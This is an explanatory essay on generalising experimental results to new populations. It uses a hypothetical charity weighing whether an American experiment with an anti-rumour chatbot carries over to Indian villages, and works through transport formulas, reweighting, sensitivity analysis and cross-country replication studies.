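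Bareinboim and Pearl (2013), in *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results*, prove that no formula exists for a diagram of this shape, in which the mediator differs between the countries and shares a hidden cause with the outcome. (Their diagram also has a hidden cause linking treatment and outcome, so researchers can't just look at people in the target country who chose the treatment. The charity has no such people to look at.) The problem can be solved by measuring the hidden cause, which here is suspicion. If the American team and the charity both asked people beforehand how much they doubted such stories, they could add suspicion to the sufficient set, and the formula would work again.

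A selection node on belief itself is a bigger problem. It means that villagers may form beliefs differently from Americans even when their trust, digital experience and conversations are the same. For instance, they might think it safer to believe a story about kidnappers when they expect no help from the police. The node points directly at the outcome, so there is no variable in between to hold fixed. Bareinboim and Pearl show that the smallest diagram with no transport formula has just this node, a treatment that affects the outcome, and a hidden cause of both the treatment and the outcome.

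Their proof describes two imaginary worlds in which researchers would observe the same things but the answer differs. For a similar example with villages, suppose half of the villagers are doubters who never believe such stories, and that in a district where a chatbot is already available, all the doubters use it and nobody else does. A survey would show that none of the users believe the story and half of the non-users do. The results would be the same in a world where the chatbot persuades nobody and in one where it persuades everyone who talks to it to reject the story. Giving the chatbot to the whole district would leave belief at 25% in the first world and lower it to zero in the second. The American experiment cannot show which world is the real one, because the node allows belief to work differently in India.

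Even without a formula, the charity may be able to work out a range. *On Transportability for Structural Causal Bandits* (2025) defines an effect as partially transportable when the diagram and data narrow the probability of the outcome to an interval smaller than 0 to 1. *Generalised Transportability via Causal Abstractions* (Felekis, Giampouras and colleagues, 2026) calculates intervals by assuming a limit on how far the differing mechanisms can shift. In its tests, on simulated data and one ecological dataset, the intervals contained the true value when the limit was large enough to cover the actual shift. The charity would have to choose the limit by judgement, and a high limit may produce an interval too wide to be useful.

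A node on forwarding is harmless if the outcome is belief. Forwarding comes after belief, so the path from the node is already blocked and nobody needs to measure forwarding. The node is a serious problem if the outcome is forwarding itself. If the charity had drawn no arrow from use to forwarding, it could have surveyed villagers to find out how often those who believe such stories forward them and how often those who don't believe them do, then combined these rates with the predicted change in belief. This would also require that no hidden cause, such as fear for one's children, affects both belief and forwarding. With the arrow in place, the charity needs to know how villagers who have talked to the chatbot behave, and no villager has talked to it. The charity would have to measure forwarding in its own trial. Even then, the diagram covers one person at a time and ignores how a forwarded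 message changes what somebody else believes.

### What the procedure guarantees

A patient person can check the paths by hand in a diagram with six or seven variables, but a larger diagram can be too complex for that. The simple criterion in Pearl and Bareinboim's paper also misses some transportable effects. Bareinboim and Pearl therefore give an algorithm that splits the diagram into clusters of variables that share hidden causes and takes each cluster's contribution to the effect in turn. If the target's own survey data determine the contribution, the algorithm uses them. Otherwise, it uses the source experiment if the contribution must be the same in both places. If neither works, it stops and returns the part of the diagram that caused the failure.

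Bareinboim and Pearl prove that this procedure is complete, meaning that it finds a correct formula whenever one exists. If it fails, no formula exists. Pearl (2018), in *Challenging the Hegemony of Randomized Controlled Trials*, concludes that nobody can dismiss the results on the grounds that "its assumptions are too strong". Any other method needs the same assumptions or others in their place.

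The guarantee depends on the diagram. If the charity leaves out a necessary selection node, the algorithm will still return a formula, but the formula will be wrong. The guarantee also covers only a given set of data, so an effect with no formula may gain one when somebody runs a second experiment or asks an extra question. Felekis and colleagues point out that an analyst with no data from the target cannot use a formula even when one exists.

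The algorithm can also fail for effects that would carry over under stronger assumptions, because Pearl and Bareinboim allow causes to combine in any way. Researchers who assume that a conversation lowers belief by the same amount whatever a person's trust or schooling could carry over effects that the general method rejects. That assumption would need its own evidence.

### The objection that nobody can draw the diagram

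The economist Angus Deaton and the philosopher Nancy Cartwright doubt that researchers know enough to use the method. Randomised trials are popular because researchers can learn a treatment's effect without understanding what else affects the outcome. Pearl quotes their argument that carrying the result elsewhere removes this advantage, because researchers must then begin with "a complete and correct specification of the causal structure". For the charity, this would mean knowing everything that shapes belief in a rumour in both countries before using the study.

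Pearl answers that the two tasks need different knowledge. Random assignment removes the influence of people's reasons for choosing a treatment, which researchers may not know, while the diagram has to show how two populations differ, which they may know a good deal about. The charity may not know why some people seek out fact-checkers but still know that its villagers have less schooling than the American panel.

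Deaton and Cartwright (2018), in *Reflections on RCTs*, reply that the charity must know both what differs and that everything else relevant is the same, since leaving a selection node off a variable amounts to claiming that the countries do not differ there. This seems right, and it follows from Pearl and Bareinboim's own definition of the nodes. The paper adds that the diagrams exclude causes that act on each other simultaneously, as supply, demand and price do. Rumours may involve such loops, if people believe stories from those they trust and come to trust those whose stories they believe. Deaton and Cartwright still recommend the method "with caveats", accepting the theorems but asking what evidence would support the claims that the theorems require.

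Khosrowi (2019), in *Extrapolation of causal effects*, distinguishes three levels at which populations can differ: they may have different amounts of a moderator, the moderator may work differently, or the chain of causes may be different. Reweighting adjusts only for different amounts. In his example, extra lessons make schooling more effective in one place and less effective in another, where classmates look down on pupils who need them. Adjusting for the number of pupils who take extra lessons would push the prediction the wrong way. To check that a moderator works the same way in the target, researchers may have to try the treatment there, and then they no longer need evidence from the source. Philosophers call this problem the extrapolator's circle.

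The circularity is hardest to avoid for belief. To confirm that digital experience changes the chatbot's effect in the villages as it does on the panel, the charity would have to test the chatbot on villagers with different amounts of experience, and that test would itself measure the effect there. Surveys can measure villagers' digital experience and trust, and a pilot can measure take-up, without measuring the chatbot's effect on belief. Khosrowi also suggests qualitative evidence. The charity could watch a few dozen villagers try the chatbot and ask them what they made of its replies. This would not estimate an effect, but it could show that people misread the replies or take them for advertising, and so reveal a selection node that the charity had missed.

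Data can sometimes test a diagram's claims. *Transportability without Graphs* (Lelova, Cooper and Triantafillou, 2025) looks for a set of characteristics such that, among people who share them, those who chose the treatment in the target have the same outcomes as those who received it at random in the source. A close match suggests that the set is sufficient and that no hidden cause distorts the comparison in the target. The method did well on simulated and partly simulated data, and returns no estimate when it finds no such set. But it needs people in the target who have had the treatment, so the charity could use it only after launching the chatbot.

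The best reply to Deaton and Cartwright is that everyone who applies a result elsewhere assumes a diagram, whether or not they draw one. Someone who expects 10 points in the villages assumes that no selection node has an open path to belief, and someone who ignores the American study because India is different assumes a selection node on every variable. Pearl and Bareinboim observe that researchers "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private". When the designers draw the diagram, a charity worker who sees no selection node on belief can object to that omission, and they then have to defend it.

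This reply shows only that a drawn diagram is no worse than an undrawn one, not that the drawn one is right. It also doesn't apply to someone who declines to extrapolate and runs a full trial in the villages, though that person will need a diagram to apply the result in the next state. A charity that cannot afford a full trial most needs support for the claim that a conversation changes belief in the same way in both countries. The charity cannot check this with a survey in the villages before launch. The most relevant evidence would come from studies that have already given people in many countries the same treatment and measured how far its effects differed.

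## Calculating the expected effect in the new country

If the charity accepts that a whole conversation has the same effect on belief in both countries among people with the same digital experience, it can use the basic transport formula to calculate the expected effect in the new country.

Imagine that the American team repeats its experiment with 1,000 new panel members and asks them beforehand how long they have used the internet. The chatbot lowers belief in the story by 10 points among experienced users, who make up 80% of the panel, and by 2 points among new users, who make up the other 20%. The average effect is

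0.80 × 10 + 0.20 × 2 = 8.4 points

A survey in the villages finds that 25% of people are experienced users and 75% are new. With those shares, the effect is

0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 2 = 4.0 points

This is reweighting. The chatbot helps each kind of villager exactly as much as it helps the same kind of American, but its average effect falls by more than half because most villagers are the kind it helps least. (These are effects on people who hold the whole conversation. Merely offering it would do less.)

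The charity can also check how wrong its survey would have to be to change the conclusion. *A Simple Measure of Robustness for External Validity under Covariate Shifts* (2021) proposes that researchers report, next to each result, the smallest change in the mix of people that would overturn a claim about it. The claim that the chatbot lowers belief by at least 5 points fails once fewer than 37.5% of people are experienced users, so it would fail in the villages even if the true share there were 35%. The claim that the chatbot lowers belief at all holds for any mix of these two groups.

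### Three ways to do the calculation

With two groups, the charity can do the calculation by hand. If it must also allow for age, schooling, language and trust, there may be hundreds of combinations, many with no panel members, and researchers need a statistical model to fill the gaps. The three standard methods differ in what they model.

**Weighting** uses a model of who took part. The researcher combines the panel with the village survey, estimates the odds that a person with each combination of characteristics came from the panel, and weights each panel member in proportion to the inverse of those odds. If the survey covers 1,000 villagers, 250 of them are experienced users, compared with 800 in the panel, so each experienced panel member counts as 250 ÷ 800 = 0.31 of a person. The survey has 750 new users and the panel has 200, so each new user in the panel counts as 750 ÷ 200 = 3.75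 people. The weighted difference between the chatbot group and the control group is 4.0 points.

This method doesn't require a model of how the chatbot affects people, but its estimate will be wrong if the model of participation is wrong. For example, the researcher might assume that people become steadily less likely to join a panel as they age, when people in their thirties are actually the most likely to join.

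**Outcome modelling** models belief instead of participation. The researcher fits one model to the chatbot group and another to the control group, uses both to predict the belief of every villager in the survey, and averages the difference between the two predictions. Suppose 40% of both experienced and new users in the control group believed the story, compared with 30% of experienced users and 38% of new users in the chatbot group. The predicted level of belief in the villages is 40% without the chatbot and 0.25 × 30 + 0.75 × 38 = 36% with it, so the estimated reduction is again 4.0 percentage points.

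An outcome model fails when it has the wrong shape, and its output doesn't show when it is predicting for people unlike anyone in the study. Suppose the team records years of internet use and fits a straight line through an effect of 2 points at five years and 10 points at fifteen. At zero years the line reaches −2, so the model predicts that the chatbot would make people who have never been online more likely to believe the story. The panel contains no such people, so this prediction comes entirely from the choice of a straight line.

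**Doubly robust** methods start with the outcome model's prediction and correct it by the model's average error among panel members, weighted to match the villages. Suppose the outcome model ignores digital experience and predicts 8.4 points for everybody. The prediction is 1.6 points too low for experienced panel members and 6.4 too high for new ones. With the village weights, the average correction is 0.25 × 1.6 − 0.75 × 6.4 = −4.4, so the corrected estimate is 8.4 − 4.4 = 4.0. If the weights are wrong but the outcome model is right, there are no errors to correct and the estimate is also 4.0. But if both the outcome model and the weights ignore digital experience, the errors cancel out and the estimate stays at 8.4.

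Egami and Hartman recommend doubly robust methods in most cases because researchers rarely know why people join panels or why effects vary. When effects vary little and the weights vary a lot, they recommend outcome modelling instead. Dahabreh, Robertson and colleagues (2018), in *Extending inferences from a randomized trial to a new target population*, warn that a doubly robust estimate can be worse than one from the outcome model alone if that model is wrong and the weights are highly uneven.

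Dahabreh and colleagues applied all three methods to a trial of heart surgery in which many eligible patients had refused to take part. Surgery lowered ten-year mortality by 3.0 percentage points in the trial, and the methods estimated a reduction of between 1.3 and 1.9 points among those who refused. None of these figures was statistically distinguishable from zero. The similar estimates suggest that the choice of model mattered little, but all three methods would be wrong if the researchers had not measured every relevant moderator.

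### What reweighting costs in precision

Reweighting makes the answer depend on the few panel members who resemble villagers. A common approximation for the effective sample size, meaning the number of equally weighted participants who would give the same precision, is the square of the total weight divided by the total of the squared weights:

1,000² ÷ (800 × 0.3125² + 200 × 3.75²) ≈ 346

Although the team recruited 1,000 participants, the village estimate is only about as precise as one based on 346 participants. With belief at 40% in the control group, the margin of error is about 6 points for the American average of 8.4 and about 10 points for the village estimate of 4.0. The charity therefore can't rule out that the chatbot has no effect in the villages or does harm. Adding another 1,000 experienced users to the panel would hardly help, because three quarters of the village estimate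 depends on the 200 new users. Recruiting 750 new users and 250 experienced ones would have cut the village estimate's margin of error to about 6 points.

Reweighting a trial to match a different population can make its estimates much less precise. In *Overlap Violations in External Validity*, Huang (2024) reweighted a trial of cash grants for young adults in northern Uganda to match the region's wider population. The estimated effect on vocational training fell from 337 hours to 207, and its standard error, a measure of sampling error, rose from 16 hours to 68. The estimated effect on earnings fell from 14,000 Ugandan shillings to about 7,200 and was no longer distinguishable from zero.

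With a small study, the correction can make the estimate less accurate. Dahabreh and colleagues simulated a trial whose participants differed strongly from the people to whom the result would apply. With 200 participants from a population of 2,000, the uncorrected result was badly biased, but weighting made the typical error larger. Counting both bias and sampling error, the typical error works out at 0.82 in the simulation's units for the uncorrected result and 1.06 for the weighted estimate. With 1,000 participants, weighting reduced the typical error from 0.67 to 0.50. Outcome modelling had a smaller error than either at every sample size, but the simulation gave it the correct model, which researchers can't count on having in a real study.

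### People the study never included

All these methods need overlap, the condition that every kind of person in the target also appears in the source study. Suppose a more careful survey finds that only 20% of villagers are experienced internet users and 50% are new ones. The remaining 30% use a phone only to send and play voice notes, because they can't read comfortably. The American panel had nobody like them, so to represent them the charity would have to divide 30% by zero.

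The two groups that the team did study contribute

0.20 × 10 + 0.50 × 2 = 3.0 points

to the village average. The voice-note users contribute 0.30 times an effect that nobody has measured. If that effect could be anywhere from −10 to +10 points, where a negative number means that the chatbot increases belief, the village average lies between 3.0 − 3.0 and 3.0 + 3.0, or from 0 to 6 points. Sampling error widens this range further.

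Researchers often avoid reporting a range by restricting the target to people like those in the study, but then they answer a different question from the one the charity asked. Others drop the characteristic that causes the problem, which is safe only if it hardly matters. In the example, dropping it means counting voice-note users as new internet users. *Transportability without positivity* (2023) criticizes both approaches.

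| Assumption about voice-note users | Result |
|---|---|
| Leave them out | 4.3 points, for the other 70% of villagers |
| They respond as new internet users do | 3.6 points |
| Their effect is between −10 and +10 points | 0 to 6 points |
| No assumption, except that 40% of them believe the story now | −15 to +15 points |

The last row is the most cautious. If 40% of voice-note users believe the story without the chatbot, the chatbot can at best lower belief among them by 40 points and at worst raise it by 60. Huang notes that ranges that rely on no assumptions tend to be extremely wide, especially when a large share of the target is missing. The range of −10 to +10 is much more useful, but the charity has to defend it. It could point out that no group on the panel moved by more than 10 points, though this is weak evidence about people who would hear the chatbot's replies instead of reading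 them.

Huang's own approach splits the error from leaving people out into the share who are missing and the difference between the effect on them and the effect on everyone else. A small missing group that responds very differently can cause as much error as a large one that responds slightly differently. She then calculates how large the error must be to overturn a result. In Uganda, people had to write a grant application and pass a screening to enter the trial, so the trial missed those without the initiative or connections to do this. To cancel the effect on training, 37% of the region's young adults would have to be missing from the trial, and being missing would have to account for 37% of the variation in how people respond. To cancel the effect on earnings, both figures would only have to be 18%.

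Huang stresses that collecting more data about the villagers doesn't solve the problem. The charity learned from the survey that its estimate didn't cover the voice-note users, and only an experiment that includes such people can measure the effect on them.

### Traits that a whole country shares

Suppose the charity also works in a country where the government has run the newspapers for decades and almost nobody believes them. Many Americans distrust the press too, and the team could estimate the chatbot's effect among them. But a distrustful American can look for another newspaper to check what the chatbot told her. Someone in the other country may have no other newspaper to check, so she may react differently even if she answers every question about trust the same way.

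Nobody on the American panel lives in such a country, while everybody in the target does, so the missing share is 100%. If the charity assumes only that the effect lies between −10 and +10 points, the range for the country is −10 to +10, whatever the American study found. A panel of a million would not narrow this range, because it would only give a more exact effect for one country. The charity needs to know how the effect changes from one kind of country to another, and data from a single country can't show that.

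Two countries give only one comparison, and a difference in effects could come from language, schooling or many other differences between them. For traits that a whole country shares, the sample size that matters is therefore the number of countries. *Knowledge Decays* likewise argues that repeating an experiment on one population is insufficient, even with large samples and detailed data on individuals.

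The traits that raise this problem depend on where the researchers worked. In an example from Egami and Hartman, a get-out-the-vote experiment in one safe Florida district gives no evidence about closely fought districts. A statewide experiment would cover both kinds, and researchers could reweight its results to match New York.

The charity's one way around the problem is to argue that the country's history affects the conversation only through something that varies among Americans. If all that matters is whether a person has another source she trusts, the team could ask panel members about that and reweight by their answers. The charity would be relying on the contextual exclusion restriction.

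### Moderators that nobody measured

The team can also miss a moderator that varies within the panel if they never asked about it. Such gaps seem to be common, since *Beyond Reweighting* (2024) found that differences in measured characteristics could not fully explain the differences between study sites. *Sensitivity analysis using bias functions for studies extending inferences* (2019) explains that researchers can in principle use their data to check whether the study included every kind of person, but not whether they measured every moderator.

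Sensitivity analysis deals with this by asking how strong a hidden moderator would have to be to change the conclusion. Asiaee, Pal and Huling (2026), in *Omitted-Variable Sensitivity Analysis for Generalizing Randomized Trials*, show that, if the moderator changes the effect in a straight line,

effect in the target = reweighted effect + strength × imbalance

The moderator's strength is how much the effect changes when the moderator rises by one unit. Its imbalance is how much higher the moderator is in the target country than in the source country, among people who are alike on everything the researchers measured.

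Suppose the chatbot lowers belief by 5 points less among parents of young children, who may think it safer to believe a story about kidnappers. The strength is then −5. If 60% of villagers have young children, compared with 20% of panel members with the same digital experience, the imbalance is 0.4. The error is −5 × 0.4 = −2.0 points, so the chatbot lowers belief in the villages by 2.0 points instead of 4.0. The effect in the villages would be zero if the chatbot lowered belief by 10 points less among parents.

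When the charity doesn't know in which direction a hidden moderator shifts the effect, it can set limits on the moderator's strength and imbalance. If the strength is at most 5 and the imbalance at most 0.4, the estimate is off by at most 2 points, which puts the effect between 2 and 6 points. Asiaee and colleagues then widen the ordinary confidence interval by 2 points at each end, so an interval of roughly −6 to 14 becomes −8 to 16. The range is reliable only if the limits are high enough. In their simulations, when they set the limit on strength too low, the range without the allowance for sampling error never contained the true effect.

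Sometimes the researchers have measured the moderator in only one place. For example, the American team might have asked about children when the village survey did not. The charity would then know how much having children changes the effect and have to guess only the share of parents in the villages, which local officials could probably estimate. *Sensitivity analysis for an unobserved moderator in RCT-to-target-population generalization of treatment effects* (2016) treats this case separately.

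Researchers judge how strong a hidden moderator could plausibly be by comparing it with the moderators they measured. If nobody had asked about digital experience, the charity would have expected an effect of 8.4 points instead of 4.0, an error of 4.4. A second moderator that was as strong and pushed in the same direction would reduce the village effect to about zero. The estimate of 4.0 is therefore fragile, even before accounting for sampling error.

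Huang (2022), in *Sensitivity Analysis in the Generalization of Experimental Results*, checked this kind of analysis against a known answer. She used an American job-training experiment with 16 sites, reweighting the result for women in Omaha, Nebraska, to match the other 15 sites and comparing it with the actual result at those sites. The reweighted estimate was a gain in earnings of $1,360. To cancel it, a hidden moderator would have needed to be more than twice as strong as race, the most influential measured characteristic. The actual gain at the other sites was $1,250, which supports the analysis's finding that the result was robust. But Omaha's unadjusted figure, about $1,110, was nearly as close, so the example is weak evidence that reweighting improves the estimate. Huang also reports that the result from a similar site was more sensitive to hidden moderators. All 16 sites belonged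 to one programme in one country, so this was a much easier test than applying an American result to India.

Comparison with measured characteristics also can't show how much a trait shared by a whole country matters, because the measured characteristics all vary among Americans.

### Claiming only the direction

If the charity can't defend an estimate of the effect's size, it may still be able to claim that the chatbot lowers belief. Egami and Hartman test such a claim by calculating a p-value for each of a study's deliberate variations in people, treatments, outcomes or places. Each p-value is the probability of a result at least as favourable as the one observed if the chatbot did not lower belief.

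The test assumes that the effect in the target lies between the smallest and largest effects in the variations. If it does, and every variation has a positive effect, the effect in the target must be positive too. The simplest version of the test therefore checks whether every p-value is below 0.05. Researchers don't need to correct for running several tests, because they conclude that the effect in the target is positive only if every test is significant.

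This rule is strict, since a single unlucky result among twelve defeats it. Egami and Hartman therefore also test whether the effect is positive in at least some number, r, of the variations. They sort the K p-values from smallest to largest and calculate

p̃(1) = K × p(1), and then p̃(r) = the larger of (K − r + 1) × p(r) and p̃(r − 1)

In their example, three outcomes have p-values of 0.01, 0.04 and 0.06, sorted from smallest to largest. The first adjusted value is 3 × 0.01 = 0.03 and the second is 2 × 0.04 = 0.08. The third would be 0.06, but an adjusted value can't be lower than the one before it, so it is also 0.08. At the usual threshold of 0.05, the researchers can claim a positive effect on at least one outcome but not on at least two, although two of the original p-values were below 0.05.

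That calculation is valid however the results are related, for example when the same people answer all three questions. P-values from separate experiments in separate countries are independent, so Egami and Hartman combine them with a less demanding formula by the statistician Ronald Fisher. With the same three numbers, it gives about 0.002, 0.017 and 0.06, so the researchers could claim a positive effect in at least two of the three countries.

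They applied the test to Bisgaard's experiments on how partisans explain economic news, which gave twelve estimates for each hypothesis from the United States and Denmark. Among opposition supporters, 11 of the 12 estimates passed. Among supporters of the governing party, 8 passed, and most of the failures were in Denmark. They suggest Germany as a possible target because it resembles Denmark politically and the United States in its economic weight. The 11 passes are strong evidence that the theory holds widely, but they do not establish the direction of the effect in Germany. The range assumption guarantees a positive effect there only if all the variations have one, and Germany might resemble the exception.

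An experiment can pass the test with its original sample but not after that sample is reweighted. Egami and Hartman also examined an experiment in Miami in which canvassers held ten-minute conversations to reduce prejudice against transgender people. They tested whether the conversations increased support for an anti-discrimination law, measured before and after people saw a hostile advertisement. Every measurement passed. When they reweighted the sample to match all registered voters in the county, the estimates were still positive but none passed at any threshold, which is consistent with weighting making estimates less precise.

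The range assumption may fail for the charity. Even if it tests the chatbot on experienced Americans, new users and an online panel in Delhi, the effect in the villages may be smaller than in any of those groups. Egami and Hartman advise researchers to include variations where they expect a smaller effect than in the target, and to accept less precision in each so that they can cover a wider range. Such variations are expensive because small effects take many participants to detect. If the chatbot lowered belief by only 1 percentage point in the group with the smallest expected effect, from 40% to 39%, the team would need about 59,000 participants in that group alone for an 80% chance of a p-value below 0.05.

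## How much effects vary between countries in repeated experiments

The charity's estimate of 4.0 points adjusts for the villagers' lack of digital experience, but not for anything that all Americans share. Researchers who repeat one experiment in many countries can estimate the average effect and how far the effects in individual countries tend to be from it. The charity works in one country, so this variation matters to it at least as much as the average.

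### Ten trials and an eleventh country

Imagine that ten teams test the chatbot in ten countries, with about 2,600 people in each, and find that it lowers belief in the story by

11, 9, 8, 5, 4, 4, 2, 1, −1 and −3 points

A negative number means that belief rose. The average effect is 4 points. Chance produces some of the spread, because each trial has a standard error of about 1.9 points. If the true effect were the same everywhere, the ten results would have a standard deviation of about 1.9. Their actual standard deviation is 4.4, and removing the part due to chance leaves

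√(4.4² − 1.9²) ≈ 4.0 points

The between-country standard deviation, usually written τ (tau), measures how much the true effect varies from country to country. Suppose a chatbot reduces belief in a story by 4 points on average, and τ is also 4 points. If the true effects follow a bell curve, the reduction is between 0 and 8 points in about two thirds of countries, and the chatbot increases belief in about one country in six.

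The standard error of the average is 4.4 ÷ √10, or about 1.4 points, so the 95% confidence interval for the average is

4 ± 1.96 × 1.4, or from 1.3 to 6.7 points

Someone who saw only this interval might conclude that the chatbot would work in an eleventh country. But it describes the average over countries like these ten. The likely range for one new country is the prediction interval, which adds the variation between countries to the uncertainty about the average:

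4 ± 2.31 × √(4.0² + 1.4²), or from −5.8 to 13.8 points

The multiplier is 2.31 instead of 1.96 because ten trials give only a rough estimate of τ. These ten are compatible with any τ from about 2.4 to 7.9.

Larger trials would hardly narrow the prediction interval. If each team recruited a million people, it would still run from −5.7 to 13.7. With a hundred countries instead of ten, it would run from about −4 to 12. To narrow it much further, researchers have to explain why the effect is larger in some countries than in others. If τ were 1 point instead of 4, the interval from the ten trials would be 1.2 to 6.8, and the charity could launch the chatbot with some confidence.

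A prediction interval also assumes that the new country resembles the countries in the trials. If all ten teams recruited online panels in large cities, the interval forecasts the result for a similar panel in an eleventh country, and the result in rural Bihar could fall well outside it.

The charity has only one trial, so it can't estimate τ, the standard deviation of effects between countries. If it borrowed a value of 4 points from similar experiments, the gap between the American and Indian effects would have a standard deviation of √2 × 4, or 5.7 points, because both effects vary around the average for all countries. Even if the American effect were known to be exactly 10 points, the Indian effect could plausibly be anywhere from −1 to 21. The width of this range depends on how much the effects of comparable treatments vary.

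### Foreign-policy opinions in seven democracies

The most encouraging evidence comes from political science. *The Generalizability of IR Experiments beyond the United States* (Bassan-Nygate, Renshon and colleagues, 2025) repeated four well-known American experiments on international relations (IR) in Brazil, Germany, India, Israel, Japan, Nigeria and the United States. All four ran at the same time in early 2023, with identical treatments and questions and about 3,000 attentive respondents in each country. They tested whether people disapprove of a leader who makes a threat and then backs down, whether people are less willing to attack a country if it is a democracy, whether international law affects their opinions, and whether their view of foreign investment depends on how the investor's country treats investment from theirs.

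These experiments gave 28 results, one for each experiment in each country. Twenty-five were statistically significant in the direction the theory predicted, and none was significant in the opposite direction. On Egami and Hartman's stricter test for sign-generalisation, the findings on threats and investment held in all seven countries. The findings on international law and on attacking democracies each held in five, and for international law the other two countries were close to the threshold.

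The clearest failure to replicate was in India, where learning that a country was a democracy changed respondents' support for attacking it by −0.01, with a confidence interval from −0.10 to 0.08. Bassan-Nygate and colleagues had planned in advance how to investigate such a result, and they ruled out inattentive respondents and an implausible scenario as explanations. Indian respondents had the weakest support for democratic norms of the seven samples, and across all countries the size of the effect varied with this support. The researchers also suggest that Indians think of their conflict with Pakistan, which has been a democracy for significant periods. That the only clear exception was in India is relevant to a charity working there, but one failure in four experiments doesn't show that India is a special case.

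The evidence is much weaker on the size of the effects. Averaged over the seven countries, the effects of threats and of democracy were about half as large as in the original American studies, and the effect on views of investment was about two thirds as large. The original studies may have overestimated the effects even for Americans, so these smaller averages do not necessarily mean that the effects are weaker in other countries. The samples were too small to show whether the size of an effect differed between countries.

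Bassan-Nygate and colleagues attribute their results to how little the effects varied between people. The samples were quite different. Of 36 comparisons with the Americans on age, education, ideology and relevant attitudes, 33 showed statistically significant differences. But hawks and doves, for example, responded to the main experiment on threats in much the same way. A test detected systematic variation between people in only nine of the 28 cases.

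The team also ran an experiment in which they expected people to differ. It isolated the reaction to a leader making a threat at all, which hawks tend to reward and doves to punish. The effect was positive in three countries, negative in two and indistinguishable from zero in the other two, and it varied detectably between people in all seven. It therefore changed direction between countries as well as between people.

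The charity can look for the same warning in the American data. The chatbot affected experienced and new internet users in the same direction, which is mildly reassuring. But one effect was five times as large as the other, which is a reason not to expect the American effect size in the villages. Bassan-Nygate and colleagues also chose four simple experiments that had given robust results in the United States. All seven countries are democracies, and all the respondents were online.

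### What counts as slight variation

*Many Labs 2*, published in 2018, made a similar check on a larger scale. It repeated 28 psychological findings, each in about half of 125 samples, which together included 15,305 people from 36 countries and territories. Only 15 of the 28 findings were replicated. The typical effect was 0.60 standard deviations in the original studies and 0.15 in the repetitions, so the original result was often a poor guide to the effect in any country, including the one where it was first found.

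The teams used τ to measure how much each effect varied between samples. Only one effect had a τ above 0.20 standard deviations, which they describe as moderate variation. Eight others had a τ of around 0.10, which they call slight. The variation was statistically significant for 11 effects, mostly the largest ones. Effects differed little between Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies and other societies, and other ways of measuring culture do not change that conclusion much. The results depended more on which effect the teams studied than on where they studied it.

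Part of this agreement is unsurprising, because several of the 28 effects were close to zero, and an effect that is close to zero everywhere varies little. For the effects that were real, whether a τ of 0.10 is "slight" depends on the size of the effect. It hardly matters to an effect of 0.60, but for an effect of 0.15 it would mean that about one sample in 15 had a true effect in the opposite direction.

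Even the variation that the psychologists call slight, a τ of 0.10 standard deviations, would be serious for the chatbot. If 40% of people believe a story, the standard deviation of that yes-or-no answer is 49 percentage points, so this τ is about 5 points. That is larger than the charity's estimate of 4.0 points, and it would reverse the effect in about one country in five. It is also larger than the τ of 4 points in the invented trials, which produced such a wide prediction interval. The open conversation about basic income in the experiment by Velez and colleagues had an effect of 0.36 standard deviations, which could vary this much and still go in the same direction almost everywhere. Small effects are therefore much harder to generalize to another country than large ones that vary equally.

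### The same tips in three samples

The evidence for caution comes from a treatment much closer to the charity's. *A digital media literacy intervention increases discernment between mainstream and false news* (Guess and colleagues, 2020) tested a list of tips for spotting false news, such as being sceptical of shocking headlines. Facebook had promoted the tips in 14 countries. The researchers showed them to a random half of each of three samples, then asked participants to rate the accuracy of true and false headlines on a four-point scale. One sample was of Americans, surveyed online in late 2018. The other two were of Hindi speakers, surveyed in spring 2019, one recruited online and one interviewed face to face in four mostly rural constituencies of Uttar Pradesh, in northern India.

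| | United States, online | India, online | Uttar Pradesh, face to face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 4,907 | 3,273 | 3,744 |
| College graduates | 32% | 76% | 6% |
| False headlines rated accurate, without tips | 32% | 49% | about 62% |
| False headlines rated accurate, with tips | 24% | 44% | no detectable change |
| Effect on the rating of false headlines | −0.196 | −0.126 | about −0.01 |
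| Effect on discernment | 0.146 | 0.063 | about 0.01 |

Discernment is the gap between the ratings people give to true and false headlines. Guess and colleagues report that the tips improved it by 26.5% in the United States and 17.5% in the Indian online sample. Each percentage is relative to the control group's discernment in that country. On the four-point scale, the Indian gain was less than half the American one. About three weeks later, the American gain had shrunk by more than half but was still measurable, while the researchers could no longer detect a gain in India.

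Take-up explains much of the difference between the two online samples. After reading the tips, 66% of the Americans answered questions about them correctly, compared with 28% of the Indians. If the tips affected only those people, their effect on discernment was almost the same in the United States (0.223) and India (0.221). This evidence is imperfect, because people who failed the questions may still have learned something, and the equivalent effects on belief in false headlines were further apart (−0.30 and −0.47). But it suggests that the countries differed more in how many people absorbed the tips than in how the tips affected those who did. The charity's pilot would measure take-up by recording how many villagers hold a whole conversation.

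The effect on belief in false headlines varied more within India than between the Indian and American online samples. It was 0.07 smaller in the Indian online sample than in the American one. Among Indian villagers it was a further 0.118 smaller, a statistically significant difference, which means there was practically no effect. The evidence on discernment is less clear, because the gap between the two Indian samples was only 0.057 and could be due to chance. The result for false headlines is more relevant to the charity, since it wants people to stop believing a false story.

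This finding shows that "India" is too broad a label for the target population. The online Indian sample was better educated than the American one, and 90% of it used WhatsApp, compared with 11% of the Uttar Pradesh sample. Anyone who had tested the tips only online in both countries would have concluded that they work in India. Interviewers also read the tips and headlines aloud to the villagers, so researchers can't separate the effect of who the villagers were from the effect of how they received the lesson. Among the roughly 400 WhatsApp users in the Uttar Pradesh sample, the effects looked similar to those in the other samples, but the estimates were imprecise. WhatsApp use there has very probably risen since 2019, so today's villagers may respond differently.

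### Development programmes and small loans

Effects vary far more in trials of development programmes than in survey experiments. The economist Eva Vivalt collected 15,024 estimates from 635 papers on 20 types of programme through the research organisation AidGrade. According to *Generalisability*, an online chapter on trial design, she found that using one study to predict the direction of the effect in a similar study gives the right answer 61% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Predictions of the effect's size are typically wrong by about 249%, so a forecast of 4 points would typically miss by about 10.

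Much of this variation comes from differences between the programmes themselves. Two trials of the same type of programme may involve different staff, budgets and content, whereas Bassan-Nygate and colleagues gave everyone the same treatment. Vivalt (2020) found that programmes run by governments had smaller effects than those run by academics or charities, even after she controlled for study size. Accounting for such characteristics appreciably reduced the variation. So if the charity hoped to hand its chatbot to a state ministry, it would have reason to expect smaller effects, whatever the pilot's results.

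In an online discussion of her work, Vivalt resisted reducing her findings to one number. She prefers τ², the unexplained variation in results, and points out that it depends on the model. It also depends on the units, so it is hard to compare between, say, school attendance and income. The 61% figure describes how badly a naive guess does, and someone who knows why programmes differ should do better.

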